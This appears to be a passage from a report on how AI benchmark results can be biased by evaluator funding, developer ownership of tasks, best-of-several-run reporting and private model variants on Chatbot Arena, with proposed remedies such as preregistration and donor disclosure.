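Selling data to developers could bias an evaluator in two directions. Scale AI or Mercor might hesitate to embarrass a customer with a low score, or might favor low scores because they suggest that the customer needs more training data. The published results don't show that either bias has occurred. Scale does share control of the Remote Labor Index with the Center for AI Safety, although developers who want a model tested have to apply to Scale.

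Some companies offer their benchmarks for training models. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks models on workflows across several office programs. Its headline score counts only fully completed workflows, but Zapier also calculates a partial-credit score, which it suggests as a reward signal for training. A model trained on the ranked tasks would overfit to them.

Government institutes have no models or training data to sell. But the CAISI and UK AISI tests described earlier covered programming and security, so they don't provide an independent check of results on office work.

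The people who write private tasks know what is in them, and some come from companies that develop models. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 private tasks by experts from companies including Google. For Agents' Last Exam, outsiders submitted 960 of the 1,490 tasks, according to Sun and colleagues, and the contributing organisations include Meta and Amazon. One contributor probably knows only a few tasks, so the advantage to their company would be small. An evaluator could remove it by leaving out those tasks when testing that company's models.

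### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A developer has a much larger advantage if it owns the tasks. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns all 300 and has the solutions to 250, but it gets only the questions for the other 50. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

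Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only ahead of announcing its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. The Decoder reported that Epoch had not systematically told the more than 60 contributing mathematicians about OpenAI's role, and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the material.

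Epoch admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough. Its contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many didn't know. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such agreements.

Even if OpenAI keeps a promise not to train on the problems, it could compare several versions of a model on the 250 problems it has solutions for and release the best one, which would overfit to the benchmark. The 50 problems whose solutions were withheld are only a weak check on this. If a model solves about half the problems, its scores on the two groups would have to differ by more than about 15 percentage points before luck became an unlikely explanation.

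Epoch AI now lists its larger donors and paid projects. The donations with stated amounts total about $50 million, with about $48 million from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. Epoch has also worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It gives no amounts for these projects, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from companies whose models it tests. When choosing partners, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most.

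### Reported and measured scores

If developers exaggerated their results, outside tests should give lower scores. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, using the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported | Measured by Epoch | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
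| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Epoch divided the gap between each reported score and its own by the standard error of its own measurement. For GPT-5, this gives 1.2 / 2.2, or about 0.5, far below the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. The largest value for any model was 1. Epoch concludes that most reported scores match its own closely and that systematic overestimation is rare.

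This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but not against small ones. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a reported score would have to be about 4 to 6 points too high to be detected. A paired test could detect smaller gaps, but developers would have to publish their models' answers to each question.

Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's. If each reported score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six would be higher about 14% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of inflation. The Mistral figure came from an outside evaluator whose result Mistral endorsed. The selection leaves out many models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose reported score was 10 points above Epoch's.

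Training contamination would raise both scores, so agreement between them doesn't show that a model earned them.

There seems to be no similar study of agents on office work. It would be harder to do, because differences between scaffolds can produce large gaps in scores without any misreporting. For example, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well models handle unfamiliar puzzles and games, ran GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a simple scaffold that works the same way for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that used the developer's own features for managing long conversations. A developer reporting the higher figure and an evaluator reporting the lower one would both have been right.

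OpenAI announced the same mean score for GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam as the archived leaderboard shows. Two separate runs would probably differ by at least a few tenths of a point, so both figures may come from the same run, in which case the match does not independently confirm the score.

Outside evaluators can't always be sure which model they are testing. The leaderboard for Sun and colleagues' benchmark includes a note that the version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic served during the test may have been less capable than the published model.

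### Picking the best of ten runs

A small gap can arise when a developer runs a test several times and reports the best result. Suppose an agent's true average is 40%, and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of ten runs is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average:

1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points

The developer would report about 42.3%, even though it ran every test honestly and never changed the agent. Just a few runs would produce most of this gain. The best of two runs would be about 0.8 points too high, and the best of three about 1.3.

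The six positive gaps in Epoch's comparison average 1.4 points. Picking the best of three runs would produce a gap of about this size if GPQA scores varied as much as in the example. Different settings or luck could explain it equally well. Reporting the average of all ten runs would remove the bias and reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to about 0.5.

Picking the best run takes people little time when a program or an AI judge does the grading. On the Remote Labor Index, having people grade ten runs would take about 1,370 hours. A developer could avoid most of that grading by having an AI judge pick the most promising run and sending only that one to people.

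### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Developers can also choose between different versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* studied this on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It combined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten private versions in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

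To see how much luck could affect scores, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper's simulations are less convincing because its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20.

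The study also found unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A developer could use this data to train a model specifically for Arena's users. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. It also said that every developer could test private versions, and that Cohere had tested more of them than OpenAI or xAI. Arena pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped.

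Arena is right that the 17-point gap could easily be noise, because two identical copies with such margins of error would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a developer who publishes only the best score exploits that noise. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. The bias is therefore probably much smaller than 100 points, but it can exceed 11 points when each version has few votes.

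The two sides also disagree about what counts as an unfair gain. Arena argues that if one version is better, finding it helps users as well as the developer. That is true only if the developer releases the version it tested and people also like it outside Arena. Meta's high-profile Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was not the version Meta released. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model optimised for human preference.

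*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score, limiting the number of private versions, retiring the same share of proprietary and open models, testing models more often when their ratings are uncertain, and listing every retired model. Arena's rules of April 2026 fully adopt the last recommendation. Developers can still test and withdraw private versions, with no fixed limit on how many. However, once a test of a public model begins, nobody can stop it, and the score must be published.

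If a developer tested a model privately, Arena (2026) now marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions at once. Some bias may remain after Arena removes the label. For example, if 3,000 early votes made a score 11 points too high, adding 2,000 new votes would still leave it about 6.6 points too high. Discarding the early votes would remove the bias but delay a reliable score.

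### Rules and what they cost

The simplest protection against selective reporting is to register each run before it starts. The developer or evaluator records the model version, scaffold, budget and number of attempts, and later publishes every result. If a developer doesn't want to reveal an unreleased model, the evaluator could keep the entry sealed until the model is released. Crashed runs are harder to handle, because the rules have to allow repeats without letting a developer call every disappointing run a technical failure.

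Limiting submissions reduces how much a developer gains by picking its best score. With the 1.5-point variation above, a limit of three would cut the expected gain from 2.3 points to 1.3. The developer could still practise on a similar test of its own, and a strict limit could prevent it from correcting an honest mistake.

ARC Prize bases each verified score on a single run, so nobody can choose among several runs, but a lucky or unlucky run can skew the score. Averaging four runs would halve this random variation but cost four times as much, and cost is already a problem. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but its two GPT-6 Astra results cost $26,000 and $19,000, so it must have made an exception or applied the cap differently.

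ARC Prize's funding rules are stricter than most. It accepts money and free computing from AI laboratories but discloses all donors. Sponsors can't see private tasks or delay results, and staff with a financial interest in a laboratory are excluded from decisions about testing it. ARC Prize publishes its results for unreleased models within 30 days of their release. An evaluator gives up little by requiring disclosure if it insists before signing, as the FrontierMath contract shows. It can give up more by refusing a veto, because a developer that dislikes the terms may withhold early access. The evaluator then can't test the model until its release, when buyers may have only the developer's own scores.

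ARC Prize also requires developers to keep no data from its private tests. This reduces the risk of leaks, but outsiders can't easily check whether a developer complies, and ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible.

Publishing transcripts lets outsiders look for cheating and setup errors, but it also reveals the tasks. Epoch AI publishes full records for most of the benchmarks it runs, behind a test meant to block programs that collect training data. For FrontierMath, it publishes records only for ten public problems. An evaluator that regularly replaces its tasks, as Berkeley plans to do about every six months, could release the transcripts for each task after retiring it.

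Labelling who produced each score takes much less work. ARC Prize lists mostly self-reported results on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, separately from the verified ones. The Remote Labor Index could do the same. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% would then go on the self-reported list unless the Center for AI Safety or Scale Labs confirmed that Scale had graded the work.
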